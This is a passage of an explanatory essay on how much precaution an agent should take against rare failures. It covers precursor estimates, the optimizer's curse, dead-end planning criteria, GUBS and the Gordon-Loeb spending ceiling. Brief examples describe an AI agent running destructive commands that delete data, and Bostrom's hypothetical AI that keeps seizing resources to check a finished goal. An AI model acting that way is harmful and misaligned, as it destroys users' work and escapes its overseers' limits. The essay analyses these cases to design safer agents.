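Accidents are rare, but the events that lead up to them are often common enough to be counted. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) defines precursors as the conditions, events and sequences that lead up to accidents. For example, near misses before the Concorde crash involved some of the same events as the crash itself.

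Precursors help because a small probability can be the product of several larger ones. Suppose a coding agent meets a credential error in one task out of 50, responds to one such error in 40 with a destructive command, and has permission to carry out one such command in five. It would then cause one deletion in 10,000 tasks, and observing 20 deletions directly would take about 200,000 tasks. If a tester can start runs from each intermediate stage, observing each step 20 times takes about 1,900 runs (1,000 + 800 + 100), although the product is less precise because it combines the errors of all three estimates.

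Recent methods for language models use the same idea. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare-event probability into a product of conditional ones. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts sampling towards half-finished outputs that look more likely to end in the failure. This method samples only from the original model, not from an altered version.

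Precursors also make it easier to measure an action's effect. Detecting that an action halves the one-in-50 rate of credential errors takes about 2,300 tasks with the action and 2,300 without it, compared with 470,000 of each for deletions. Using the credential result to estimate the effect on deletions assumes that deletions would halve as well. If the remaining credential errors are the confusing ones that lead to destructive commands, the action may prevent very few deletions.

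Multiplying probabilities can be similarly misleading when failures share a cause. Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 times will fail together once in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but as often as once in 100 if the same fault disables both. The National Academy of Engineering recommends checking for this with precursor records, where related faults will appear together more often than the model predicts. However, a strict definition of what to report leaves out events that nobody anticipated, while a loose one produces so many false alarms that people stop taking the system seriously.

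### Judgement and confidence

When there is no data on how often a failure happens, someone has to guess its probability. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, whom the National Academy of Engineering quotes, found that breaking a problem into parts usually improves such judgements, especially when uncertainty is high. Errors in one part may offset errors in another, and a different expert can judge each part. An engineer may be unable to judge whether a deletion has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening, but know roughly how often credentials expire. Rare events give experts little feedback, which makes their judgements less reliable. Hindsight also distorts that feedback, because after an accident people tend to believe that it was always likely.

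An AI model can also estimate the probability that its own plan will fail. Its estimates are calibrated if, among all the plans to which it gives a 10% chance of failure, about one in ten fails. This is easy to check at 10% but hard at 0.1%, because even 3,000 runs without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Calibration also isn't enough to decide which plans need a precaution, since a model that gives every plan a 2% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated if 2% of them fail. The model has to estimate the probability of failure after the extra action separately, and the tester has to check that estimate too.

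### The optimizer's curse

An agent that chooses the mitigating action with the highest estimated saving should expect to save less than it estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest is likely to be one whose error was on the high side. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average.

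Suppose three precautions would each require 5 actions and save 4, so none is worth taking. If the agent's estimates of the savings have errors with a standard deviation of 2, the highest of the three estimates averages 5.7. About two times in three, at least one precaution will appear to save more actions than it requires, compared with less than one time in three if the agent had considered only one. With 30 such precautions, the highest estimate would average about 8, twice the true saving.

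The optimizer's curse affects clean test records too. If a developer tests ten versions of an agent 300 times each, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one will have a perfect record is about 40%. The 3/n limit is therefore too low for a version chosen because it passed, though it is valid for one chosen before the test. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper revised some of the simulated figures but kept the finding that disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. A precaution that is clearly better than the others will therefore usually rank first because of its true value rather than luck.

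The Bayesian remedy is to start with an expectation about how much precautions of this kind save and pull each estimate towards it, with the least reliable estimates moving most. If true savings are normally distributed around m with standard deviation t, and an estimate e has an error with standard deviation s, the corrected estimate is

m + (e − m) × t²/(t² + s²).

Suppose precautions save 4 actions on average (m), with a standard deviation of 1 (t). A rough estimate that one precaution saves 7 actions, with a standard error of 2 (s), is corrected to 4.6. A more careful estimate of 5.5 for another, with a standard error of 0.5, is corrected to 5.2. If each precaution takes 5 actions, the agent should reject the first and take the second, even though the first had the higher original estimate. The correction depends on reasonable values for m and t. The obvious source is a record of past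 precautions, but the savings in that record are also estimates, since they depend on failures that never happened.

### Doubt about the action and about the list

An agent may also be unsure whether a precaution works. If it cares only about expected loss, it can use the average effect. For example, a fix that has a 50% chance of eliminating the risk of a failure, and otherwise does nothing, is worth the same as one that is certain to halve that risk.

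Li and Peter (2018), in *Should We Do More When We Know Less?*, found that for a risk-averse agent, the effect of uncertainty about how well a precaution works depends on whether the precaution reduces the probability of a loss or its size. Suppose a precaution lowers the probability of failure from 10% to either 0% or 4%, with equal chances. The agent will still either fail or not, and its overall chance of failing is 2%, so the precaution is worth exactly as much as one that certainly lowers the probability to 2%. Now suppose a precaution lowers the loss from 100 to either 0 or 40, with equal chances. A risk-averse agent would rather lose 20 for certain, so this precaution is worth less to it than one that certainly lowers the loss to 20. In both cases, the uncertainty leaves the average effect unchanged. If the agent learns that a precaution works less well on average, the precaution is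 worth less whether it reduces the probability or the size of the loss.

The agent can't estimate the probability of each failure missing from its list, but it can estimate an upper limit on their combined probability. If 300 tasks have passed without any unlisted kind of failure, the combined rate of such failures is probably below 1%. Williams and colleagues used similar reasoning for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies, and that there would be no more than ten new kinds. On those assumptions, the audit would probably find any new kind that occurred in more than one in 35,000 replies, and it found none.

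Such limits hold only while the future resembles the sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each request in a small test set was to produce a bad answer, then used the ten worst to predict the worst request in a much larger set. When they went from 900 requests to 90,000, their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. But both sets came from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this method usually overestimates risk, but can underestimate it when the small set misses a rare group of especially dangerous cases. Amos-Binks and colleagues make a related criticism of self-driving cars, which developers test in closed simulations before releasing them into an open world, where some have crashed after mistaking a concrete barrier for the horizon.

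Unlisted failures affect the decision only if the action changes their probability or the loss they would cause. Otherwise they add the same amount to expected loss with or without the action, and the amounts cancel. A calculation based on the list understates the benefit of an action that also protects against unlisted failures, as an out-of-reach backup does, and overstates the benefit of one that might introduce new ones.

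### What probability would change the decision

An agent often doesn't need an accurate probability, only to know whether it is above or below the point where the decision changes. Break-even analysis finds that point, as with the one-in-four gust that makes the grappling hook worth packing. If an action costs c and prevents a fraction r of failures that each cost L, it is worth taking when the probability of failure is above

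c/(rL).

Suppose an agent can spend two minutes checking a booking before submitting it. A wrong booking takes ten hours (600 minutes) to sort out, and the check catches half of them. The check breaks even when the probability of a wrong booking is 2/(0.5 × 600), or one in 150. If one booking in 50 has gone wrong in the past, the agent should check. It doesn't need to know exactly how good the check is, because catching one mistake in six would be enough. If 3,000 similar bookings have gone through without a problem, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000 and the agent can skip the check.

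With only 300 clean bookings, the answer is less certain. The best guess of one failure in 600 favours skipping the check, but a process that fails once in 150 bookings would still produce 300 clean ones about 13% of the time. In such a close case, the convention used for the best guess, or knowledge of how similar bookings have gone, may matter more than the record.

The agent can also work out how effective the action would have to be to justify the time it takes. If one booking in 500 goes wrong, the expected loss is 1.2 minutes, so a two-minute check isn't worth it even if it catches every mistake. If a precaution fails Hand's formula, read literally, the agent can reject it without estimating its effect, so the formula is a useful first screen.

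Break-even analysis helps least when a failure would cause a very large loss. If a wrong booking wasted 1,000 hours instead of ten, the break-even probability would be one in 15,000, and an agent would need 45,000 bookings without an error to be reasonably sure that the true rate was lower. Few agents have that much experience of one task, so the decision would depend heavily on whether 1,000 hours was an accurate estimate of the loss.

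## Setting the cost of a failure against the cost of an action

An agent can compare the ten hours lost to a wrong booking with the two minutes a check takes, because both are amounts of time. Other failures have no obvious equivalent in time. If an agent drowns, or deletes the only copy of a file it needs, it is in what planning researchers call a dead end, a state from which the probability of reaching the goal is zero whatever the agent does.

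In the standard model, the stochastic shortest path problem, each action has a cost until the agent reaches a goal state, and the best policy is the one with the lowest expected total cost. An agent in a dead end can never reach a goal, so its total cost grows without limit. If every policy has some chance of leading to a dead end, every policy has an infinite expected cost, and a policy that fails once in a million attempts scores no better than one that always fails.

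The designer then has to decide how much extra cost to accept for a better chance of success. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) presents two approaches, one that treats failure as infinitely bad and one that gives it a finite penalty. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) adds a third, which limits how much cost can matter and gives a bonus for success.

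### Putting success first

Let P(π) be the probability that policy π reaches the goal, and C(π) its expected cost over the runs that do. The simplest criterion, MAXPROB, ranks policies by P(π) alone, so a route of ten steps and a route of ten thousand tie if they are equally likely to succeed. The dual criterion breaks such ties by cost. It ranks π above π′ if

P(π) > P(π′), or P(π) = P(π′) and C(π) < C(π′).

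A success-first agent considers cost only when two options have exactly the same probability of success, so it will accept any added cost for any improvement in that probability, however small. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) gives the example of a traveller at home at 11 a.m. who has to be at the airport by 11 p.m. Leaving now gives a 0.999 chance of arriving on time, and leaving in two hours gives 0.998. A success-first traveller leaves now. Under the basic rule, giving up two hours to reduce the risk by one in 1,000 makes sense only if missing the deadline is at least as bad as losing 2,000 hours.

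Crispino's master's thesis, *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta e algoritmo de busca* (2023), adds the example of an engineer who believes that more preventive maintenance always makes an aircraft safer. By the success-first criterion, the engineer should spend every available hour on maintenance. The thesis also proves that for any increase in cost, however large, and any gain in the probability of success, however small, there is a problem in which a success-first agent accepts that increase for that gain.

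### A price on failure, with the right to give up

The alternative is a failure penalty, D, in the same units as action costs. Freire and Delgado compare a policy that succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. A success-first agent takes the dearer policy. If the agent pays these costs whether or not it succeeds, the expected totals with a penalty are 1,000 + 0.10D and 1 + 0.11D, so the dearer policy wins only when

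0.01D > 999, or D > 99,900.

Over 100 attempts, the dearer policy costs 99,900 more and prevents one failure on average. A designer who chooses it has therefore put a price of at least 99,900 on a failure, perhaps without meaning to. (Freire and Delgado's costs cover successful runs only. If failed runs cost nothing except the penalty, the threshold is 89,911.)

Kolobov and colleagues show that charging the agent a penalty D only when it enters a dead end can make a hopeless state look better than a hopeful one. Suppose D is 100 and a state has only one action, which costs 10.1, reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, slightly more than the cost of already being in a dead end. An agent minimizing its expected cost would therefore prefer certain failure to a chance of success. A higher penalty would fix this state,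 but for any D there is another state with the same problem. If its only action costs ε(D + 1) and succeeds with probability ε, its expected cost is D + ε.

Their solution is to let the agent pay D and give up in any state. The cost of a state, J(s), is then the smaller of D and the cost of carrying on in the best way:

J(s) = min{D, minₐ [cost of a + expected J of the next state]}.

Because the agent can now stop at any time at a cost of D, no state costs more than a dead end. Every state therefore has a finite cost, and the standard algorithms work again. The designer also doesn't need to know which states are dead ends, since an agent that can't reach the goal will do best to stop and accept the cost D.

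Letting the agent give up also changes the meaning of the penalty, D, which becomes the highest cost the agent would accept to reach the goal. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive on time, while a regular airline is much cheaper but involves a connection that the passenger could miss. They set the penalty for missing the concert at the price of the ticket and conclude that a rational agent takes the airline. But the ticket money is spent either way, so a better figure for D is the value of attending the concert, which they also mention.

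When failure carries a penalty, the agent values success only as a way to avoid that penalty. In another of their examples, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, and another costs 1 and reaches it half the time. With a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. That indifference is correct if 4 is the true cost of a failure. If 4 is only a rough guess, a slightly lower guess would have made the agent choose the second action and succeed only half the time.

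### Crossing the river

Freire and Delgado test the criteria on a problem in which an agent must cross a river. The map is a grid of 5 columns and 100 rows, with a bank on each side and three columns of water between them. A waterfall runs along row 1 of the water, and a bridge crosses at row 100. The agent starts on one bank at row 2, and its goal is on the other bank at row 1. Every move costs 1. Walking always works, but each stroke in the water has a fixed probability of failing, in which case the current carries the agent one row towards the waterfall. The bridge route never fails and takes 201 moves (98 up, 4 across and 99 down).

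The agent can also walk part of the way up and swim from there. Suppose it always swims straight across once it is in the water. If it enters at row y, a successful crossing takes 2y + 1 moves however far the agent drifts, because each row of drift takes one move and saves one on the walk down. Entering one row higher therefore adds two moves and gives the agent more room to drift. A failed attempt takes nearly as many moves as a successful one, so the agent should walk up another row whenever doing so lowers its chance of drowning by more than 2/D.

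In the roughest river that Freire and Delgado tried, a stroke fails with probability 0.8. The agent drowns if it drifts to row 1 before completing three successful strokes, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that for each starting row. The best choices are:

| Failure penalty | Where the agent crosses | Cost of crossing | Chance of drowning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | row 22 | 45 | 13% |
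| 1,000 | row 37 | 75 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | row 50 | 101 | 0.11% |
| 1,000,000 | row 74 | 149 | 0.001% |
| Success first | bridge | 201 | 0 |

The bridge has a lower cost than every straight swim only when the penalty exceeds about 65 million. In a calmer river, where a stroke fails with probability 0.4, an agent facing a penalty of 1,000 walks only as far as row 11, for a cost of 23 and a 0.3% chance of drowning. Success-first agents walk to the bridge in both rivers because they ignore how small the remaining danger is.

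Freire and Delgado's own results, where the agent could follow any policy, show the same pattern. As they raised the penalty from 1 to 10,000, the agent took longer and safer routes but never went as far as the bridge. They also tried a discount factor γ, which multiplies the cost of each move by γ once for every move before it. If each move costs one unit, being stuck forever costs 1/(1 − γ), so discounting works much like a penalty of that size. With γ at 0.999999999, equivalent to a penalty of a billion, the agent did use the bridge in the roughest river.

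The table also shows that a rough penalty may be good enough. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 26 moves to the crossing, so a designer whose penalty is off by a factor of ten either wastes at most a few dozen moves per attempt or accepts an extra 1% chance of drowning.

A single penalty can't describe two kinds of failure, though. In this model, an agent that stays on the bank receives the same penalty as one that drowns. Suppose drowning is as bad as losing 1,000,000 moves, but getting across is worth only 100. The best swim takes 149 moves, and its remaining danger is equivalent to about 10 more, so the agent should stay where it is. If a designer sets the single penalty at 1,000,000 to reflect drowning, the agent will swim anyway, because staying carries the same penalty. Giving up and each kind of disaster should have separate penalties.

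Some designers may find it easier to name an acceptable failure rate than a penalty for failure. In *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, Otsubo (2024) minimizes cost subject to a cap on the probability of failure, arguing that success-first policies can be too conservative and that it is unclear what failure rate a given penalty will produce. In the rough river, the agent goes to row 38 under a cap of 1%, at a cost of 77. The best policy under a cap may choose at random. With the two policies that fail 10% and 11% of the time, tossing a coin between them meets a cap of 10.5% at the lowest average cost, 500.5.

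A cap on risk still implies a number of extra actions per failure avoided, and that number can vary widely from task to task. Going from row 37 to row 38 takes 2 more moves and lowers the chance of drowning by about 0.18 percentage points, or roughly 1,100 moves per death avoided. In the calm river, the same 1% cap implies a different number. An agent that applies one cap to many tasks will therefore take too many extra actions on some and too few on others.

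### Failures treated as infinitely bad

Kolobov and colleagues use an ascent of Mount Everest to illustrate an infinite penalty. Every route carries some risk of death, and they suggest that people can assign an infinite penalty to their own death. Every route then has an infinite expected cost, so Kolobov and colleagues use the dual criterion, which chooses the route with the best chance of reaching the summit and uses cost to break ties.

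The Everest example is weaker than it looks, because climbers who put an infinite value on their lives would stay at home, where it is safer. The criterion also depends only on whether the agent reaches the goal. Turning back alive in a storm and dying near the top both count as failures, so a climber who followed the criterion would press on whenever that improved the odds of reaching the summit, even if turning back was the way to survive. To protect the climber, the designer would have to make survival the goal or give death a separate penalty.

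An infinite penalty is also unnecessary. Kolobov and colleagues prove that each problem has a finite threshold above which a penalty produces exactly the same best policies as an infinite one. For Freire and Delgado's two policies the threshold is 99,900, and for a straight swim across the rough river it is about 65 million. On 21 test problems, a penalty of 500 was enough, and solving them this way was at least ten times faster than solving the versions with an infinite penalty. Raising the penalty to 500 million changed the solution time by no more than a factor of 1.5.

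The threshold depends on the problem, and Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to find it in advance. Freire and Delgado prove that no single penalty works for every problem. For any penalty D, there is a task whose most reliable route costs more than D, and in that task the agent will take a less reliable route or give up. This is a defect only if success should take priority over cost. If D is what the goal is worth, it is sensible for the agent not to incur a cost above D to reach it.

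### A bounded utility with a bonus for success

Freire and Delgado want an agent that puts reaching the goal first but will still accept a slightly lower chance of success to save a lot of cost. Their criterion, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), gives each run a utility:

U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it doesn't.

C is the total cost of the run and K is a constant bonus. The function u falls as cost rises but stays between a minimum and a maximum. The best policy has the highest expected U. In the river experiments, u(C) = e^(−0.1C), which falls from 1 towards 0.

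Because u is bounded, the bonus can outweigh any cost. If K is larger than the whole range of u, every run that reaches the goal ranks above every run that doesn't, no matter how expensive the successful run was. The agent is still choosing between probabilities, so it can give up a little success to save cost, but the criterion limits how much. A policy with a lower chance of success, P′, can beat one with a higher chance, P, only if

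P′/P > K/(K + range of u).

With a range of 1 and a K of 1, the agent never accepts less than half the success rate it could have had. To guarantee that it chooses a success rate of 0.90 over 0.89, whatever the two policies cost, the designer needs a K above 89. That threshold covers the worst case, so the agent can switch at a lower K, as it does at about 81 with the river's utility function and costs of 1,000 and 1. No fixed penalty gives the same guarantee. If the more costly policy cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, the penalty would have to rise from 99,900 to 999,900 to have the same effect.

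In the river, Freire and Delgado raised K from 0 to 30. With K at 1, the agent reached the goal with a probability above 0.96 at every strength of current they tried, and raising K further kept increasing the cost of its route. In the roughest river, under this utility function, taking the 201-move bridge instead of the 75-move swim lowers utility by less than 0.001, while removing the 1.1% chance of drowning raises it by 0.011. The agent therefore takes the bridge, and would do so even if the bridge were a million moves away. K can be set without considering the costs only because, beyond a certain point, extra cost no longer affects the agent's choice. An exponent smaller than 0.1 makes utility fall more slowly, and Freire and Delgado found that it gave a better balance between cost and success in the roughest river.

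The other drawback is that the best action depends on how many moves the agent has already made. Suppose K is 1 and the agent can take a 10-move route that succeeds 90% of the time or a 30-move route that always succeeds. If it hasn't moved yet, the short route has an expected utility of 0.9 × (1 + 0.37) = 1.23 and the long one 1 + 0.05 = 1.05, so it takes the short one. If it has already made 20 moves, the figures are 0.94 and 1.01, so it takes the long one. The agent's position and options are the same in both cases, but the long route's 20 extra moves reduce its utility less in the second. With a failure penalty and additive action costs, past moves don't affect the choice.

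Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019) prove in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* that, with an exponential utility function, there is a level of accumulated cost beyond which the best policy always puts success first. In a version of the river problem, this threshold was 44 moves for a river 50 rows long and 123 moves for one 100 rows long. An exact solution has to store an action for every state at every level of accumulated cost up to the threshold, although policies that changed at only five well-chosen levels did almost as well.

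The river example also shows how many moves the last small gain in safety can take. The agent had a 1% chance of falling in at each step along the bank, so no route was certain to succeed. In the longer river, the success-first policy reached the goal with probability 0.961 and took 94.0 moves on average, while GUBS reached it with probability 0.959 and took 61.6. The success-first policy therefore used about 32 more moves per run to gain 0.2 percentage points, or around 16,000 moves for each failure avoided. GUBS was right to save those moves if a failure is less bad than 16,000 extra moves, but its utility function sets that trade-off only indirectly. A failure penalty requires the designer to set it directly, which is a good reason to prefer one when costs add up and the designer can say how many moves avoiding a failure is worth.

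### An agent that never stops checking

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes what could happen if an agent cared only about success and lost nothing by acting. A programmer tells an AI to make a million paperclips and expects it to stop there. But a reasonable agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed. The AI may have miscounted, so it does better to count again than to halt.

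Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted, and each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. If it stops now, its probability of success is 0.99. One recount raises this to 0.999 and a second to 0.9999, but no number of recounts raises it to 1. The dual criterion uses cost only to break ties, and there is never a tie because another recount always gives a higher probability of success. Recounting is harmless in itself, but the agent has the same reason to build better counting machines, post a guard at the warehouse and set up a reserve factory in case the first batch is defective. Bostrom calls the result infrastructure profusion, in which the agent keeps converting resources into means of securing a goal that it has almost certainly achieved.

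The argument assumes there is always some action that makes failure less likely. Extra actions can also cause failures, as they seem to have done in the simulated kitchen. If every recount risked losing a few paperclips, the agent might do best to leave them alone. But it would stop completely only if doing nothing were safer than everything else it could do, and a more capable agent has more alternatives.

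The most direct way to limit excessive checking is to give each action a cost. Suppose failure has a penalty of 1,000,000 and each recount costs 1,000. The first recount is worthwhile because it lowers expected loss by 9,000. The second would lower it by only 900, so the agent stops after one. If the penalty were a billion, the agent would stop after four. Even a very large penalty leads to a modest amount of checking because each recount removes most of the remaining doubt, but with an infinite penalty the agent would never stop.

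A penalty on actions restrains the agent only if it covers everything the agent sets in motion. Otherwise, the agent could start a program that performs a million recounts and be penalized for only one action. An action can also do great harm with little effort. The command that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so a penalty on time would have done little to prevent it. Bostrom allows for an exception if the agent's goal also penalizes strategies with an excessively wide impact. That would address the harm directly, but the designer would have to define impact and decide how much is acceptable.

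The form of the cost also matters. In GUBS, each extra action lowers utility by less than the one before. Under the river's utility function with a K of 1, an agent that has already made 200 moves can lose only about two billionths of a unit of utility from further moves. It would accept any further cost to remove a failure probability greater than that. Adding up action costs and giving failure a finite penalty avoids this problem, because the thousandth recount costs as much as the first.

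Another proposed remedy is satisficing, in which an agent accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 99% chance of success, instead of looking for the best. The agent with a 1% doubt about its paperclips could then halt. But it could also build the reserve factory, since that plan also meets the 99% threshold and the rule doesn't require the smaller plan. Telling the agent to choose the lowest-cost plan that meets the threshold prevents this and turns satisficing into Otsubo's capped problem, but the cost must again cover everything the agent sets in motion.

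The threshold also has to be attainable. In the river where the agent can fall in from the bank, the success-first policy reached the goal with a probability of 0.961, so no plan can meet a 99% threshold. An agent instructed to keep improving its plan until one met the threshold would again work without limit. A designer can avoid this by setting the threshold as a share of the best achievable probability, or by letting the agent give up and incur the penalty.

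## Choosing how many actions to spend on one failure

Once a designer has assigned a penalty to a failure, the agent can work out how many actions to take to prevent it. If the agent can repeat a mitigating action, or take several similar ones, and each helps less than the one before, it should continue only while the next action's benefit outweighs its drawbacks.

For example, suppose a failure has a probability of 0.2 and would cost 100, and each action costs 1 and halves the probability:

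| Actions taken | Probability of failure | Benefit of the latest action | Residual risk | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 5% | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 5.25 |
| 5 | 0.625% | 0.625 | 0.625 | 5.625 |

The fourth action saves 1.25 and costs 1, so it is worth taking. The fifth would save only 0.625, so the agent stops after four. This reduces the total expected cost from 20 to 5.25 and leaves a 1.25% chance of losing 100.

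The agent has to compare the benefit and cost of each action in turn, because comparing total savings with total costs would give a very different answer. Nineteen actions would pass the comparison of totals, since they save almost 20 and cost 19, but they would leave the agent barely better off than doing nothing.

The break-even test for a single action applies again before each new one. If every action costs c and removes a fraction r of the remaining risk, the agent should continue while

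residual risk > c/r,

which is 2 in the example. If the expected loss is below c/r at the start, even the first action isn't worth taking. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a model of firms that deploy AI systems, where the best spending on defence is zero if the first unit would save less than it costs.

As with recounting the paperclips, a much larger loss justifies only a few more actions. If the loss from failure is 1,000 instead of 100, the agent should take seven actions instead of four. Taking seven when the loss is 100 raises the total expected cost by 1.9, while taking four when the loss is 1,000 raises it by 7.9. So when the agent is unsure of the loss, taking an extra action or two is often the smaller mistake.

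### Buying a better check

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive the same test for AI agents that pass work along a chain. Each agent can pay for a more thorough check of the work it receives. The next level of checking is worth buying if its extra cost is no more than

λ(1 − g)μ × the extra share of faulty inputs it catches.

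Suppose a faulty output causes a loss λ of 100, the input is faulty with probability μ = 0.2, and the agent introduces an error of its own, which the check can't catch, with probability g = 0.1. A check that catches 60% of faulty inputs reduces the expected loss by 10.8, so it is worth spending 5 on. Spending another 5 to catch 80% would reduce the expected loss by only 3.6 more.

This test treats the share of faulty inputs as fixed, but checks throughout a long chain also lower that share for later agents. If each agent introduces an error 2% of the time, almost every output is eventually faulty without checks. By Anand and Singh's formula, a check at each stage that catches one inherited error in ten reduces the eventual share of faulty outputs to 17%. A designer choosing one level of checking for the whole chain should therefore compare total costs at each level. These results come from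 a simplified model, which Anand and Singh tested with simulations rather than working agents.

### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, study the same decision for a firm protecting its data. Their model has become a standard way to set security budgets. Let v be the probability of a breach, L the loss it would cause, and S(z) the probability that remains after the firm spends z on extra protection. The firm wants to minimize

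z + S(z)L.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before. At the best level of spending, the last dollar saves exactly one dollar on average. For the two families of curves they examined for S, the best spending never exceeded 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss, vL.

Exponential decay, in which every unit of spending removes the same share of the remaining risk, shows where the number comes from. If S(z) = ve^(−az), where a sets how fast the risk falls, the total cost is z + vLe^(−az). Setting its derivative to zero gives avLe^(−az) = 1, so the best spending is

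z* = ln(avL)/a.

Dividing by the expected loss and writing x for avL gives

z*/(vL) = ln(x)/x.

The derivative of ln(x)/x is (1 − ln x)/x², which is zero when x = e. The largest possible share is therefore ln(e)/e = 1/e.

The quantity x is the rate at which the first bit of spending reduces expected loss. When x is below 1, protection isn't worth buying. When x is very large, a small amount of spending removes most of the risk, so spending more adds little benefit. The share of expected loss worth spending peaks at x = e, where the firm spends 37% and another 37% remains as residual risk. In the halving example, x is about 13.9 and the best spending is 19% of the expected loss, or 3.8 actions, which rounds to the four in the table.

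The 37% figure is a ceiling and makes a poor target. In the halving example, spending up to it would buy seven whole actions and give a total expected cost of 7.16 instead of 5.25. The ceiling also applies only to new spending. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) explains that v already reflects the protection the firm has in place.

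Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm shouldn't necessarily spend most on its most vulnerable data. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), which they wrote with Lei Zhou, gives a hypothetical example of a manufacturer deciding how much to spend on protecting each database, in steps of $1 million. One database has an 80% chance of a breach that would cost $100 million, and another has a 20% chance of an equally costly breach. The manufacturer should spend $3 million on the first and $4 million on the second, although the first starts with four times the expected loss. The example assumes that spending reduces risk faster where vulnerability is higher, so after $3 million is spent on each, the remaining expected loss is $1.25 million for the first database and $5 million for the second.

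### Where the ceiling fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling held for every curve that met their conditions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't. His counterexamples use curves of the form

S(z) = v(1 − z/b)^k,

where b is the amount of spending that removes the danger completely. Suppose the expected loss is 20, b is 20 and k is 2. The total cost is z + 20(1 − z/20)², which is lowest at z = 10. The firm spends half of its expected loss on protection and keeps a residual risk of 5.

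Gordon and Loeb's conditions require k to be slightly above 2, so the best spending can approach but never reach half the expected loss. Their conditions also rule out removing a danger completely, but Willemson shows that changing the far end of the curve fixes this without affecting the best spending. If the curve's second derivative doesn't have to be continuous, k can be close to 1, and the best spending can approach the whole expected loss. At k = 1.1, it can reach 79%. With k this low, each unit of spending saves almost as much as the one before until the danger is gone, so the firm has little reason to stop early.

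The ceiling does hold if no unit of spending removes a larger *share* of the remaining risk than earlier units did. To see why, let h be the rate at which spending removes the remaining risk at the best level, z*. The last unit saves exactly what it costs, so h times the residual risk is 1, and the residual risk is 1/h. Earlier spending removed risk at a rate of at least h, so the residual risk is also no more than vLe^(−hz*). Therefore

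1/h ≤ vLe^(−hz*), which gives z* ≤ vL × hz*e^(−hz*).

The expression hz*e^(−hz*) is never more than 1/e, so z* is never more than vL/e. In Willemson's curves, the share of risk removed keeps rising because the last units of spending eliminate all the remaining risk.

An all-or-nothing precaution can also be worth taking when it exceeds the 37% ceiling. Feldman and Kim's $60 precaution is worth taking on its own, although it costs 60% of the expected loss. In NBeacons, if the probability of a gust is 0.3, the expected loss is 3.6 actions. The grappling hook takes 2 actions, or 56% of that loss, and reduces the loss by 2.4 actions, so an agent that applied the 37% ceiling would wrongly leave the hook behind.

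### How people use the rule now

*Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (Maryland Smith Research, 2026) describes a new paper in which Gordon, Loeb and Zhou apply their ceiling to attacks that use AI. They still say that spending should generally stay below 37% of expected loss. They list eight difficulties in setting a budget, including uncertainty about the probability of a breach and the difficulty of seeing what is saved when attacks fail. To deal with rapid change, they recommend updating the estimates continually. ActiveCyber (2026), a trade blog, reports that the original model has more than 2,100 citations, with more in 2025 than in any earlier year.

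In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) extend the rule to controls on AI agents, such as human review and circuit breakers that halt an agent. They say an organization should budget no more than a third of the expected harm for these controls, and that spending more is over-insuring. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured the harm from an unreviewed action in a real deployment, so the organization has no reliable figure for calculating this limit.

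The rule also depends on the shape of the curve. A circuit breaker can't be installed in part and may remove most of a danger at once, so it could be worth well over a third of the expected harm. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) cites Willemson's result and warns that the rule doesn't follow from Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions. Willemson's later paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, reviews a study of email viruses that favoured one of Gordon and Loeb's curves. It finds the support weak because the study compared only their two families of curves, and concludes that no particular curve has enough evidence. An organization that can estimate what the next control would save should use that estimate instead of the ceiling.

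The original model also covers a single decision, but risks change over time. Callegaro and colleagues model attacks that come in bursts, because each attack makes another more likely for a while, and defences that gradually become obsolete. In their simulations, a firm that adjusted its spending as attacks arrived did significantly better than one with a fixed plan. An agent that has just had a near miss should likewise recalculate, because more actions may now be worth taking.

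### Lowering the probability or the size of a loss

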